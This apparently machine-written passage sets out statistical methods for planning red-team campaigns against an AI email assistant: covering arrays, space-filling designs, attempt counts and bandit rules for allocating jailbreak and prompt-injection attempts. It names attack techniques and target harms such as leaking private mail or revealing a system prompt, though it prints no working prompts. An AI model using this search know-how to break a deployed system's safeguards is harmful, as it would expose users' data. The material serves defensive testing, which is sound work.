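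Combining two weaknesses can also make an attack less effective. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) reports on a small pilot of a technique that disguises a harmful request as a gap in a dataset for the model to fill. The researchers expected the technique to work better when they also required the answer in a language other than English, but it consistently worked less well. Both studies suggest that testers cannot predict how a technique and a language will work together from how each performs alone. Covering all pairs is therefore a reasonable minimum, though neither study shows that it is enough.

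### Spreading attempts over a continuous space

Some properties of an attack are numbers rather than categories, such as a document's length and how far into it the attacker hides an instruction. Testers can divide each into a few levels or choose values directly.

A *Latin hypercube* with $n$ tests divides the range of every factor into $n$ equal intervals and places exactly one test in each. With 40 tests, each test puts the hidden instruction in a different fortieth of the document, and the document lengths are spread just as evenly. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses this method to vary the starting conditions of simulated agents.

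*Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2014) explains that a Latin hypercube estimates an average more precisely than random draws do. The gain depends on how much each factor matters by itself, and the design does not help with the part of the result that comes from interactions. A random Latin hypercube can also leave large gaps. For example, if the instruction is always near the end of long documents and near the beginning of short ones, each factor is evenly spread, but all the tests lie close to a diagonal and none has a long document with an early instruction.

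A *maximin* design avoids crowding by choosing the set $S$ of $n$ tests whose two closest members are as far apart as possible:

$$\max_{S}\ \min_{x,y\in S,\ x\neq y}\lVert x-y\rVert$$

Maximin designs tend to push tests towards the edges of the space and can cover individual factors unevenly, so Lin and Tang recommend choosing the best maximin design from among Latin hypercubes. An easy approximation is to draw many random Latin hypercubes and keep the one with the largest minimum distance between points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents plan chemistry experiments, does this with 128 draws.

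An even spread also helps testers predict results at points they did not try. Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, review a bound on the prediction error. The bound shrinks with the *fill distance*, which is the distance from the most remote untested point to its nearest test. It holds for functions that vary smoothly. Smoothness may be a fair assumption for document length, but it is doubtful for wording, where a small edit can turn a refusal into a successful attack.

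To spread a batch of text prompts, testers can write many candidates, use an encoder to turn each into a point in space, and select a well-spread subset. They have to start with candidates because they cannot pick an empty point and work out which prompt belongs there. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) selects statements this way for an experiment on language models, and *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) selects training prompts. Both use a greedy procedure that starts with one text and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from everything chosen so far.

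The greedy procedure spreads out prompts only within the pool of candidates, and only by the encoder's measure of distance. Lin and Tang call spreading tests evenly over a space with many dimensions "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking". For prompts, the procedure is therefore more useful inside a cell than across the whole attack space. The email assistant's testers can use the array to choose the 48 cells, write perhaps 20 prompts for each, and use the greedy procedure to pick five that differ from one another.

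### How many attempts per cell

Covering arrays and Latin hypercubes both come from fields where repeating a test is usually pointless. Lin and Tang's designs are mainly for computer simulations that always produce the same output from the same input. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) states the usual model of software faults, in which one passing run rules out a fault in every combination of settings it contains. An AI system that refuses an attack once may comply the next time, so a single failed attempt does not rule out a failure in any of the combinations it contains.

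If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If the true success rate is 5%, five attempts in a cell have only a 23% chance of producing at least one success, while thirty attempts on a technique have a 79% chance. To reach 95% for each cell, the testers would need 59 attempts per cell, or 2,832 for the whole array. They should therefore use the first batch mainly to judge techniques, languages and other levels. Individual cells will stand out only if they are very weak. Five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success when the true rate is 50%, and a 67% chance when it is 20%.

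The formula also shows why the testers should use five different wordings rather than repeat one five times. Suppose the 5% rate arises because one wording in ten works half the time and the rest never work. Five independently chosen wordings still have a 23% chance of producing at least one success. If the testers pick one wording and repeat it five times, the chance falls to about 10%, because they will usually have picked one that never works.

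Repeats are useful instead for finding out how reliably a particular prompt works. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response led to the wrong classification for 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends at least three responses per prompt. Testers can save most repeats until after the first batch and use them on the prompts that succeeded.

Repeating a prompt also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without a jailbreak. Three automatic judges found at least one success for 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests, while a manual check found one for about 42%. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will flag at least one response in a set of 100 harmless ones 63% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues add that if one success is enough to count a prompt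 as broken, anyone can raise the success rate by sampling more often. The email assistant's testers should fix the number of attempts in advance and report successes per attempt.

### Correlated attempts

Attempts in the same cell share a harm type, a technique, a language and a channel, so their results tend to be similar. Five such attempts reveal less about the attack space than five attempts in different cells. The *design effect* measures the loss. It is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the attempts were independent. With $m$ attempts in each group, it is approximately

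$$1+(m-1)r$$

Here $r$ is the *intraclass correlation*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If $r$ is 0, the attempts can be treated as independent. If $r$ is 1, all the attempts in a group have the same result, so any after the first add no information.

With $m=5$ and $r=0.1$, the design effect is 1.4, so the 240 attempts provide about as much information about the overall success rate as $240/1.4\approx171$ independent ones. Confidence intervals for that rate should be about 18% wider than those calculated as if all 240 attempts were independent.

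The correlation is often higher when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones. At that correlation, the email assistant's 240 attempts would give as much information as 118 independent attempts.

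More attempts in the same group cannot make up for this, because together they never count as more than $1/r$ independent attempts. With $r=0.1$, a thousand attempts in one cell count as fewer than ten when the testers estimate the average over all cells. The same limit applies to repeated verdicts from a judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when language models rated each item in one benchmark ten times, the ten ratings counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

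The correction applies to the overall rate. Running the same prompts on two versions of the assistant makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult prompt is difficult for both.

Testers also need to state what they are counting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore work out the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is the one users would experience. Kaur also warns against counting each message as a separate trial when the attacker adapts to the model's replies.

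### The result of the first batch

Suppose the email assistant's testers try five different wordings in each of the array's 48 cells, and 12 of the 240 attempts succeed.

| Technique | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique 3 (role-play) | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| The other seven techniques | 210 | 3 | 1.4% |
| All | 240 | 12 | 5% |

If all the techniques worked equally well and the attempts were independent, the chance of any one technique producing nine or more of the 12 successes would be about three in a million. Correlation within cells makes such a result more likely, so the testers should check whether the nine successes come from several of the six role-play cells or from just two. They also cannot yet tell which other factors matter. The array has only one cell that uses role-play in French, in a tool result that tells the assistant to delete or hide mail, so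 if its results differ from the rest, the cause could be the language, the channel or the harm type.

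## Adding a batch without losing coverage

After the first batch, the email assistant's testers have 240 attempts left. Using a covering array, they have tried every pair of levels but only 192 of the 504 triples. They will want to follow up the role-play successes, but they also have to decide what to do about the 312 untried triples.

A team will waste part of its second batch if it ignores the first when planning. Reusing the rule that generated the first array would produce the same 48 cells. A random draw of 144 cells from all 576 would repeat about 12 of the old cells and leave about 100 triples untried. Excluding the old cells from the draw would still leave about 90 untried. An extension that takes the old cells into account can cover all 504 triples with the same 144 attempts.

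### Extending a covering array

The usual method is *seeding*, in which testers keep the cells they have already tried as fixed rows and add only cells that contain a combination not yet covered. *Towards Incremental Adaptive Covering Arrays* (Fouché, Cohen and Porter, 2007) uses seeding to build stronger arrays from weaker ones.

For the email assistant, a simple rule does this. The first batch tried each harm type $i$ and technique $j$ in one language, number $(i+j)\bmod 4$. The testers now add the other three languages. For each added language $\ell$, they set

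$$\text{channel}=(i+2j+s)\bmod 3$$

where $s$ is 1, 2 or 1 when $(\ell-i-j)\bmod 4$ is 1, 2 or 3. For example, the first batch tried role-play aimed at deleting or hiding mail only in French, in a tool result. The second batch tries it in Hindi in a user message, in Swahili in a retrieved document and in English in a user message.

Every combination of harm type and technique now occurs in all four languages and all three channels. The remaining triples combine a language and a channel with either a harm type or a technique, and checking them one by one confirms that they all occur too. The two batches together have 192 cells. No array of strength 3 could have fewer, because there are 6 × 8 × 4 = 192 combinations of harm type, technique and language, and each cell contains only one. Starting with pairs therefore didn't require any extra cells.

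The new cells fall into three groups of 48, one for each value of $(\ell-i-j)\bmod 4$. Each group is a covering array by itself and contains all 158 pairs.

| Cells tried so far | Triples covered | Share of 504 |
|---|---|---|
| First batch (48) | 192 | 38% |
| With the first new group (96) | 320 | 63% |
| With the second new group (144) | 424 | 84% |
| With the third new group (192) | 504 | 100% |

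The testers should run the groups one after another, with the tests in each group in random order. If they have to stop early, each finished group will have covered all the pairs once more.

The extension also makes it harder to miss the four-cell weakness, which is one combination of harm type, technique and channel that works half the time in any language. The first batch had a 68% chance of missing it. After one attempt in each new cell, a third of the possible combinations have had five attempts, a third have had two and a third have had one, so the chance of a miss is

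$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac1{32}+\tfrac14+\tfrac12\right)\approx 26\%$$

If the testers had instead spent all 240 attempts on new wordings in the original 48 cells, the chance would still be 67%.

A later batch's *coverage reserve* is the part that testers spread over the whole attack space, whatever the earlier results. Here the reserve is 144 attempts, which leaves 96. The testers could use those 96 to try two more wordings in each of the 48 combinations that have had only one attempt, which would lower the chance of missing the weakness to 14%. But they would then have no attempts left for following up role-play.

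The testers can keep a smaller reserve if they choose which triples matter. Suppose they expect technique, language and channel to interact, but think harm type matters less. There are 96 triples of technique, language and channel, and the first array already contains 48 of them. Each of the other 48 needs one new cell, which can have any harm type.

The advanced version of ACTS, a free program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can build arrays that mix strengths in this way. NIST's *User Guide for ACTS* describes an extend mode, in which the program starts with the user's tests and adds those needed to complete coverage. Testers whose first batch followed no simple rule can use this mode instead of working out a formula. The program can also check whether an existing set of tests covers every combination of a given strength.

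The fixed rows should be the attempts the testers actually made, which may differ from those they planned. A mail filter may have stopped an attack before the assistant saw it, or an attack written as false authority may turn out to be imitated formatting. NIST similarly warns that a test containing an impossible combination does not run properly, so any valid combination that appears only in that test remains untested. The email assistant's testers should remove failed runs and correct the labels before they extend the array.

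### What seeding saves

Fouché and colleagues calculated how many tests seeding would save for the database program MySQL. They considered 13 of its settings, which have 110,592 possible combinations, and a single test could take more than two hours. In the conventional approach, a tester who does not know how many settings cause a failure builds separate arrays of strength 2, 3 and 4. With three arrays at each strength, this takes 1,302 tests. Seeding reduced the number by 27%, to 946.

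A tester who knew from the start that strength 4 was needed could have begun at that strength and run 870 tests, slightly fewer than with seeding. But seeding gives earlier results. If three settings cause the failure, a tester who uses seeding has covered every combination of three after 337 tests, while one who runs the strength-4 arrays as a unit has to wait for all 870. These figures come from the array sizes for one program, and Fouché and colleagues call their conclusion tentative.

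They used three arrays at each strength because some failures, like many in AI systems, do not occur every time. The arrays contain mostly different tests, taken where possible from the next, stronger array, so the repetition also covers part of the next stage. The email assistant's three groups of 48 cells work the same way. Each pair gets at least three more attempts, and together the groups complete the coverage of triples.

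Full coverage can take many tests when there is no simple rule for constructing them. In *SeqTG*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran two common array generators on 100 randomly generated systems and found that the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. The generators pick tests that cover many new pairs at once, and the pairs left at the end rarely fit together in one test. Their own program starts with the tests from a fast generator, then searches more thoroughly for tests that cover the remaining pairs. It prioritizes pairs from factors with many levels, since other tests are least likely to cover those by chance.

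Forbidden combinations make the search harder still. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that finding the smallest set of tests for all pairs of on-off settings is easy, but once some pairs are ruled out, no known method is fast in every case. Red-teamers do not need the smallest set, because a few extra attempts take little effort and give a second look at some combinations. If covering the last few triples would take up a large part of the batch, the testers can leave them out and name them in their results.

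In *Finding Interaction Faults Adaptively using Distance-Based Strategies*, Bryce, Colbourn and Kuhn generate tests one at a time, making each as different as possible from those before it. This method suits testers who do not know how many attempts they will be able to make, because they can stop at any point.

### Adding tests along numeric scales

Numeric factors, such as a document's length or the depth at which an attacker hides an instruction, have no list of combinations to complete, so the aim is to put new tests in the gaps between old ones.

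Suppose the testers used a Latin hypercube of 40 tests, with one test in each fortieth of every scale. A second Latin hypercube of 40, planned from scratch, would put another test in each fortieth, possibly right next to the first. They can avoid this by dividing each scale into eightieths. Each fortieth then has one half with an old test and one empty half, and one new test goes into each empty half. All 80 tests together form a Latin hypercube. The original 40 are a *nested* Latin hypercube inside the larger one, and a design that grows this way over several stages is a *sequential* Latin hypercube.

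Doubling the number of tests always works, but adding a different number may not. If the testers added only 20 tests to the original 40, they would have to divide each range into sixtieths, and two old tests on either side of a boundary between fortieths could fall into the same sixtieth. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Sequential good lattice point sets for computer experiments* that formulas for such designs restrict the number of tests or stages, while search programs are more flexible but slow for large designs. Their method allows any number of stages, but the total number of tests at each stage must be a multiple of the previous total.

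*Low-discrepancy sequences* do not need sizes fixed in advance. The *discrepancy* of a set of tests measures how far it departs from an even spread. In its simplest form, one takes every box with a corner at the origin, compares the share of tests inside the box with the box's share of the space, and records the largest difference. A low-discrepancy sequence lists points in an order that keeps this difference small wherever the tester stops. For a single scale from 0 to 1, such a sequence can begin

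$$\tfrac12,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac34,\ \tfrac18,\ \tfrac58,\ \tfrac38,\ \tfrac78,\dots$$

To add a batch, testers continue from where they stopped. The Sobol and Halton sequences do the same for several factors at once.

This flexibility means that coverage cannot be the best possible at every size. Nogales Gómez, Pronzato and Rendas (2021), in *Incremental space-filling design based on coverings and spacings*, point out that the best designs of different sizes do not contain one another. On a single scale, the best place for one test is the middle, but the best places for two are a quarter and three-quarters of the way along, so a tester who has already used the middle can no longer have the best pair. The researchers therefore judge a sequence by the gaps it leaves at every length. In cubes of every dimension they tried, their method left smaller gaps than low-discrepancy sequences.

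### Augmented uniform designs

A low-discrepancy sequence helps only if the first batch came from the same sequence. *Augmented uniform designs* start with any set of old tests. Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Hyperparameter Optimization via Sequential Uniform Designs*, developed a program called AugUD to construct them, as part of a method for tuning the settings of machine-learning models. If $D_1$ is the old batch and $\phi$ is a measure of discrepancy, the new batch is

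$$D_2^*=\arg\min_{D_2}\ \phi(D_1\cup D_2)$$

In words, AugUD looks for the new tests that make the old and new tests together as even as possible.

AugUD divides each scale into levels and begins with any new batch that makes every level occur equally often across the old and new batches combined. It then picks one factor and swaps its values between two new tests, leaving the old tests unchanged. For example, a test with a long document and a test with a short one exchange lengths and keep everything else. AugUD tries several such swaps, keeps the best one, and moves to the next factor. Sometimes it accepts a swap that makes the combined design slightly less even, because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. It loosens the limit on such swaps when it is accepting few changes and tightens it when it is accepting many.

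To test the program, Yang and Zhang took five points at random from a uniform design to serve as the old batch and added enough points to bring the total to between 8 and 30. They did this for 2 to 24 factors, ten times for each combination, and compared AugUD with four other ways of adding points:

| Method | How it chooses the new points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | draws them at random | baseline |
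| Nested Latin hypercube | makes a new Latin hypercube without regard to the old points | less even than nested uniform |
| Nested Sobol | makes a new Sobol sequence without regard to the old points | less even than nested uniform |
| Nested uniform | makes the new points even among themselves | more even than random |
| AugUD | makes old and new points even together | most even in every case compared |

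Here "nested" means only that the tester places a new design in the same space as the old one. The old and new tests need not fit together as they do in the nested Latin hypercubes above.

AugUD's advantage over random additions shrank as the number of factors grew. Yang and Zhang also scored the methods on the same discrepancy that AugUD minimises, which favours AugUD. The comparison is good evidence that planning the two batches together fills gaps better, but it doesn't show how many more failures a tester would find with the extra evenness. That gain would be small if most failures depended on one or two factors that the first batch had already covered well.

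### Adding prompts to an embedded set

For text, the testers can reuse the greedy procedure from the first batch, which always adds the most distant candidate next. This time they start with every prompt they have already tried.

The greedy procedure leaves a gap at most twice as large as the best possible choice of prompts would. Suppose the testers use it to add $k$ prompts, and the most remote candidate is still at distance $r$ from the nearest attempt. Those $k$ prompts and the remote candidate are $k+1$ texts, each at least $r$ from the others and from every old attempt. With any other choice of $k$ candidates, either one of these texts would be nearest to an old attempt, at distance $r$ or more, or two of them would share the same nearest new prompt. Since those two texts are at least $r$ apart, that prompt would be at least $r/2$ from one of them. Either way, the gap would be at least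 $r/2$.

The guarantee applies only to the candidates, as Nogales Gómez and colleagues emphasise for their own setting.

AugUD itself does not work for choosing prompts. It swaps one number between two vectors, and usually no prompt corresponds to either of the resulting vectors. It is also designed to spread points evenly over a whole box, but real texts occupy only part of an encoder's space, so testers who tried to fill the rest would be looking for attacks that nobody could write.

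Coverage also gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. A box with eight dimensions already has 256 corners, more than the 240 attempts in a batch, and encoders commonly use hundreds of dimensions. Simulations with many inputs are often manageable because only a few inputs matter. *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (Yu and Joseph, 2026) describes how testers can find those few by changing one input at a time, which an ordinary space-filling design does not do. Testers can change a prompt's language and keep the rest of the attack, but they cannot change only the 200th number of its embedding.

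A prompt can be chosen because it differs from those already tried, but similarity to an earlier prompt is a weak reason to reject it, since a paraphrase may succeed where the original failed. That reason is weakest when the earlier prompt was a successful attack.

The farthest candidates may also be the strangest, such as garbled text that the encoder places far from everything else. Testers should remove candidates that are unusable as attacks before running the procedure. For reporting the remaining gaps, a high percentile of the distances is more informative than the maximum, which a single odd text can determine. Nogales Gómez and colleagues also recommend a high percentile for numeric designs because it is more stable.

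### When the list of attacks grows

Suppose that, between the two batches, the email assistant's testers find attacks that include an instruction not to refuse. None of their eight techniques fits, so they add a ninth, "constraint on the reply".

The new technique forms pairs with six harm types, four languages and three channels, or 13 pairs in all. The total rises from 158 to 171, and pair coverage falls from 100% to 92%, although the testers have lost none of their results. Six new cells are enough to restore it. The rule from the first batch still works if the new technique is number 8:

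| Harm type | Language | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Sends private mail | English | retrieved document |
| Sends unapproved message | French | tool result |
| Deletes or hides mail | Hindi | user message |
| Gives false summary | Swahili | retrieved document |
| Reveals system prompt | English | tool result |
| Writes abusive text | French | user message |

The testers need at least six cells, because each cell contains only one harm type. The new technique also adds 54 triples, and covering those takes 24 cells. The testers get the 24 by extending these six cells to the other three languages, using the rule for the second batch.

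Besides restoring the percentage, the testers should give the new technique 30 attempts, as many as every other technique had in the first batch. If the new technique works 5% of the time, six attempts have a 26% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 79% for 30 attempts. The testers could spread the 30 across all 24 cells, perhaps with one attempt in each and a second wording in six of them.

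Adding a new factor changes more than adding a new level. If the testers add tone, with three levels, the total rises from 158 pairs to 221. The old attempts already had a tone, though nobody recorded it. If all of them were neutral, they cover 21 of the 63 new pairs, and coverage is 81%. The testers have to determine each attempt's tone from the saved texts. ACTS can fill in missing values, by default at random, which is harmless for tests that nobody has run yet but could record the wrong tone for a past attempt.

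Testers may also split a level. Role-play was the most successful technique in the first batch, so they may want to separate attacks that give the assistant a persona from those that tell a fictional story. If each of the six role-play cells included wordings of both kinds, pair coverage stays at 100% after relabelling. If all 30 attempts used personas, it falls to 92% because nobody has tried a story, a gap the old list didn't show.

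The taxonomy needs a version number. Testers should save the full text of every attempt, record which version they used to label it, and relabel old attempts whenever a definition changes. They should then recompute coverage for all batches under the newest version, so that every figure is based on the same categories.

Version numbers also guard against changes that only make coverage look better. For example, merging two thinly tested languages into "other languages" would raise measured coverage without any new attempts. The date of each change shows whether the testers made it before or after they knew the results.

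### When the target changes

Fouché and colleagues planned tests for a database whose code sometimes changed several times a day, so results soon went out of date. An AI system can change as easily, for instance when a provider replaces a model but keeps its name, and coverage of the new version then starts again from zero.

If the email assistant changes between the two batches, the 144 new cells alone cover all 158 pairs on the new version, but only 408 of the 504 triples. The testers can cover the other 96 by repeating one attempt from each of the first array's 48 cells. These repeats also show whether the assistant has become easier to attack. If 5% of attacks still succeed, as in the first batch, 48 attempts should produce two or three successes, and seven or more would occur only about 1% of the time.

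The same repeats would not reveal an improvement, because there would be a 9% chance of no successes even if nothing had changed. To detect a fix, the testers need to repeat the successful attacks both before and after the change. An attack that succeeds half the time is likely to appear among the first batch's successes and then fail on half of its reruns, so six of the 12 successful attacks could fail on the new version even if the developer had fixed nothing.

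Suppose the testers run each of the 12 attacks three times before the change and three times after it, for 36 runs on each version. If about half the runs succeed on the old version, a fall of less than about 23 percentage points could easily be due to chance. So 36 runs per version are enough to confirm a thorough fix but not a modest improvement. Testers who suspect a provider is changing the model without notice can run the same attacks at the start and end of every batch.

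A new judge is easier to deal with because the testers can use it to rescore the saved responses, with no further attempts on the assistant.

If the ninth technique and a new version of the assistant both arrive between the batches, the coverage reserve takes up most of the second batch. The 144 cells for the original triples, 30 attempts with the new technique and 48 repeats add up to 222 of the 240 attempts, before any reruns of the successful attacks. The testers could instead complete only the triples of technique, language and channel, which would take 48 cells and leave 114 attempts for role-play and anything else that looked weak in the first batch.

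## Using earlier results to choose the next targets

Suppose neither of those changes happens, and the email assistant's testers start the second batch with the same assistant, the same eight techniques and all 240 attempts. Role-play is their most promising technique. It succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, while the other seven techniques together succeeded in 3 of 210. The testers have to decide how many attempts to use on role-play and how many to spread over the rest of the attack space.

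### A fixed split

The simplest rule is to set the size of the coverage reserve first and use the rest to follow up the lead. The cells that extend the first array come in groups of 48, with six cells per technique in each group, so the reserve can be one, two or three groups.

| Coverage reserve | Attempts per technique | Chance of at least one success if the technique works 5% of the time | Left for role-play |
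|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 240 |
| 48 | 6 | 26% | 192 |
| 96 | 12 | 46% | 144 |
| 144 | 18 | 60% | 96 |

With a reserve of 96 attempts, each technique gets 12, and a technique that works 5% of the time has a $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%, chance of succeeding at least once in them. With no reserve, that chance is zero for every technique except technique 3, role-play. A technique that works 5% of the time had a 21% chance of never succeeding in the first batch, and 12 more attempts lower the chance that it never succeeds in either batch to 12%.

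Keeping the reserve means the testers get fewer role-play successes. If role-play keeps working 30% of the time, 144 attempts produce about 43 successes and 240 produce about 72. (The true rate is probably lower, because the testers chose role-play for having the highest observed rate.) The developer would learn little more from the extra 29 successes.

The testers should also spread the targeted attempts across cells. Role-play has 72 cells (6 harm types × 4 languages × 3 channels), of which the first batch tried six. Two attempts per cell would use exactly 144 attempts and give each harm type 24, each language 36 and each channel 48. If the success rates in two languages then differed by more than about 21 percentage points, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

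A fixed split assumes very little, and it works tolerably well even if the lead turns out to be a fluke, because testers use the reserve regardless. But the results don't determine how large the reserve should be, so testers have to judge how much finding a new weakness is worth compared with learning more about a known one.

### Bandit rules

A *bandit rule* uses the results so far to choose each new attempt. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler who does not know which machine pays best must divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines he has hardly tried.

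The simplest bandit rule is *epsilon-greedy*. With probability $\varepsilon$ the program picks an option at random, and otherwise picks the one with the best record. *ADVERSABENCH* (Khandelwal, 2026) used this rule with $\varepsilon=0.2$ to choose among five ways of rewriting a prompt, keeping a separate record for each category of task. If the email assistant's testers used it with $\varepsilon=0.4$, about 96 of their 240 attempts would be random picks, or 12 per technique on average. This is nearly the same as a reserve of 96, except that the number per technique would vary by chance.

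Epsilon-greedy can settle on an option too early. In Khandelwal's data, the most used kind of rewriting, adding a misleading constraint, succeeded in 9 of 16 attempts. Two other kinds succeeded every time, but the program had used one only four times and the other only twice. Those are too few uses to tell whether the perfect records were luck.

*Thompson sampling* takes the amount of evidence into account. For each technique $i$, with $s_i$ successes in $n_i$ attempts, the program draws a plausible success rate at random:

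$$\theta_i\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1+s_i,\ 1+n_i-s_i)$$

Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each technique from that technique's Beta distribution, uses the technique with the highest draw, and updates that technique's success and failure counts with the result. The Beta distribution describes how plausible each success rate is, and it narrows as attempts accumulate. A technique with few attempts has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw and is tried again.

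For role-play, the first batch gives a Beta(10, 22) distribution, with draws averaging 31%. A technique with no successes in 30 attempts has a Beta(1, 31) distribution, and its draws exceed 10% only about 4% of the time. If the three other successes came from three different techniques, role-play would have the highest draw about 99% of the time. Testers who planned the whole second batch this way would use about two of the 240 attempts on the other seven techniques.

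Thompson sampling is designed to maximize the number of successes and treats them all as equally valuable, so the fiftieth role-play success counts as much as the first success with encoded text. It also assumes that each technique has a fixed success rate, regardless of language or channel. Testers who want many different failures therefore need to change what counts as a success, for instance by counting only the first in each cell, or set aside some tests that the rule doesn't allocate. Zhang and colleagues do something similar in CART, which uses Thompson sampling but has a preset probability that determines how often it pursues known weaknesses after the opening scan.

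### A bandit for millions of combinations

Counting successes separately for each option works for eight techniques but fails when there are so many options that most will never be tried. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. They had about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics for getting around refusals, which make about 670 million possible pairs. Each pair of one request and one tactic forms an instruction for an attacking model, which then writes the prompt.

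The researchers trained a small neural network to predict which pairs would succeed. An encoder turns the request and the tactic into ten numbers each, and these 20 numbers form the network's input $x$. In each trial the program draws 500 pairs at random and gives each one a score:

$$\hat r\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \mu=f(x),\qquad \sigma^2=\lambda\,g^{T}U^{-1}g$$

Here $\mu$ is the network's prediction and $\sigma^2$ measures how uncertain that prediction is. The vector $g$ contains the slopes of the prediction with respect to the network's weights, and it is similar for similar pairs. The matrix $U$ records the pairs tried so far. After each trial the program adds the chosen pair's slopes to it,

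$$U\leftarrow U+g\,g^{T}$$

which lowers the uncertainty for that pair and for others like it. The program tries the pair with the highest score, then retrains the network on the judge's verdict. It also removes every successful pair from later trials, so repeating a single pair cannot raise the success rate.

The constant $\lambda$ controls how much the program explores, because a larger value makes the scores more random. Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per setting. Against Llama-3-70B, the results were:

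| How the program chose pairs | Success rate | Different requests among the successes | Different tactics among the successes | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.8% | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Bandit, $\lambda=1$ | 15.5% | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Bandit, $\lambda=0.01$ | 45.0% | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

The setting with less exploration had almost three times as many successes as the setting with more, but they came from fewer requests, each used about four times on average. The setting with more exploration beat random choice on both success and variety. Random choice is therefore a poor standard for a coverage reserve if the testers already know that attempts in large parts of the space rarely succeed, though they can only learn this from earlier attempts there.

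The method assumes that similar texts have similar chances of success. One result supports this. When the researchers used an encoder that was worse at placing texts of similar meaning close together, the program learned more slowly and succeeded less often. The results also depend on the judge, an automatic classifier that may have produced both false positives and false negatives.

The network has 2,201 weights, so 240 results would be very little training data for it. A small campaign could more realistically start with results from another system. Without retraining, the bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 18% to 25% of attempts against Llama-3-70B, compared with 8.8% for random choice.

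### One best attack per cell

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan and colleagues keep only one attack per cell of the grid, so a hundred more successes in a cell can improve only that one entry. The program still uses earlier results, because it creates each new attack by rewriting an old one.

The email assistant's testers could apply this to the 48 combinations of harm type and technique by making five attempts at each. Role-play would get 30 of the 240 attempts, compared with about 238 under Thompson sampling. The testers could still use what they learned, for example by keeping the business setting of a successful role-play attack when they write an attack that claims false authority.

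This rule suits testers who want one working example of as many kinds of attack as possible. It assumes that all cells deserve equal effort and that an attack from one cell is a useful starting point for another. But the finished grid doesn't show how often each stored attack works or whether other attacks in the same cell also work. A developer who blocks the stored attack may wrongly conclude that the cell is safe.

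### Predicting where attacks succeed

*Bayesian optimisation* takes a more general approach than counting successes per technique. It fits a statistical model to the attempts so far, and for every possible input $x$ the model gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. One common rule is to try the input with the highest value of

$$\mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much uncertainty counts. In 2023 Lee and colleagues applied Bayesian optimisation to the red-teaming of language models. In its basic form, the method looks for the single input with the highest score, whereas testers usually want to know how far a weakness extends.

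Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, look for the whole region of inputs that work as attacks. They use *active learning*, in which a program chooses the tests that will most improve its model. They developed the method for image classifiers, where an attack is an altered picture and the classifier's output probabilities show how close the attack came to working. Attacks are scored so that a score of zero or more means success.

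The program searches in two kinds of places. To find the edge of a region, it favours points with high values of

$$c\,\beta\,\sigma(x)-|\mu(x)|$$

where $c$ is another constant. This value is high when the predicted score is near zero or very uncertain. To fill in the interior, the program uses

$$\beta\,\sigma(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\,P(x)\,\big(1-P(x)\big)+w\,P(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the model's estimate of the chance that $x$ succeeds and $w$ sets how much that chance counts. A further term keeps the chosen places apart. The program then runs several tests around each place, refits the model and repeats.

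Both formulas fail if the model is wrong about where the region lies, because the program will keep testing in the wrong place. Gibson and colleagues therefore set aside part of the budget for inputs drawn at random from the whole space, and use the results to correct the model's predictions. They tested this on mathematical functions with 100 dimensions and a budget of 650 queries, and scored each map from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the true region. Setting aside 50 random queries raised the score from 0.16 to 0.32 on one function, from 0.003 to 0.29 on a second and from 0.10 to 0.46 on a third. Setting aside 375 lowered the first function's score to 0.03.

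This suggests a second reason to keep a coverage reserve in red teaming. Attempts spread over the whole space can show that the testers are wrong about an old weakness, as well as find new ones. For example, if the reserve's attacks work about as often without role-play as with it, role-play's apparent advantage in the first batch was probably a fluke.

The rest of the method is harder to apply to red-teaming. Gibson and colleagues can compute a picture for any point they choose, but red-teamers cannot do the same with prompts. Their program also uses information about how narrowly an attack failed, while a judge often reports only success or failure. A judge that grades replies on a scale would help if its grades were consistent. The email assistant's testers could fit a much simpler model that predicts success from the four factors, but 12 successes are too few to estimate how those factors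 interact.

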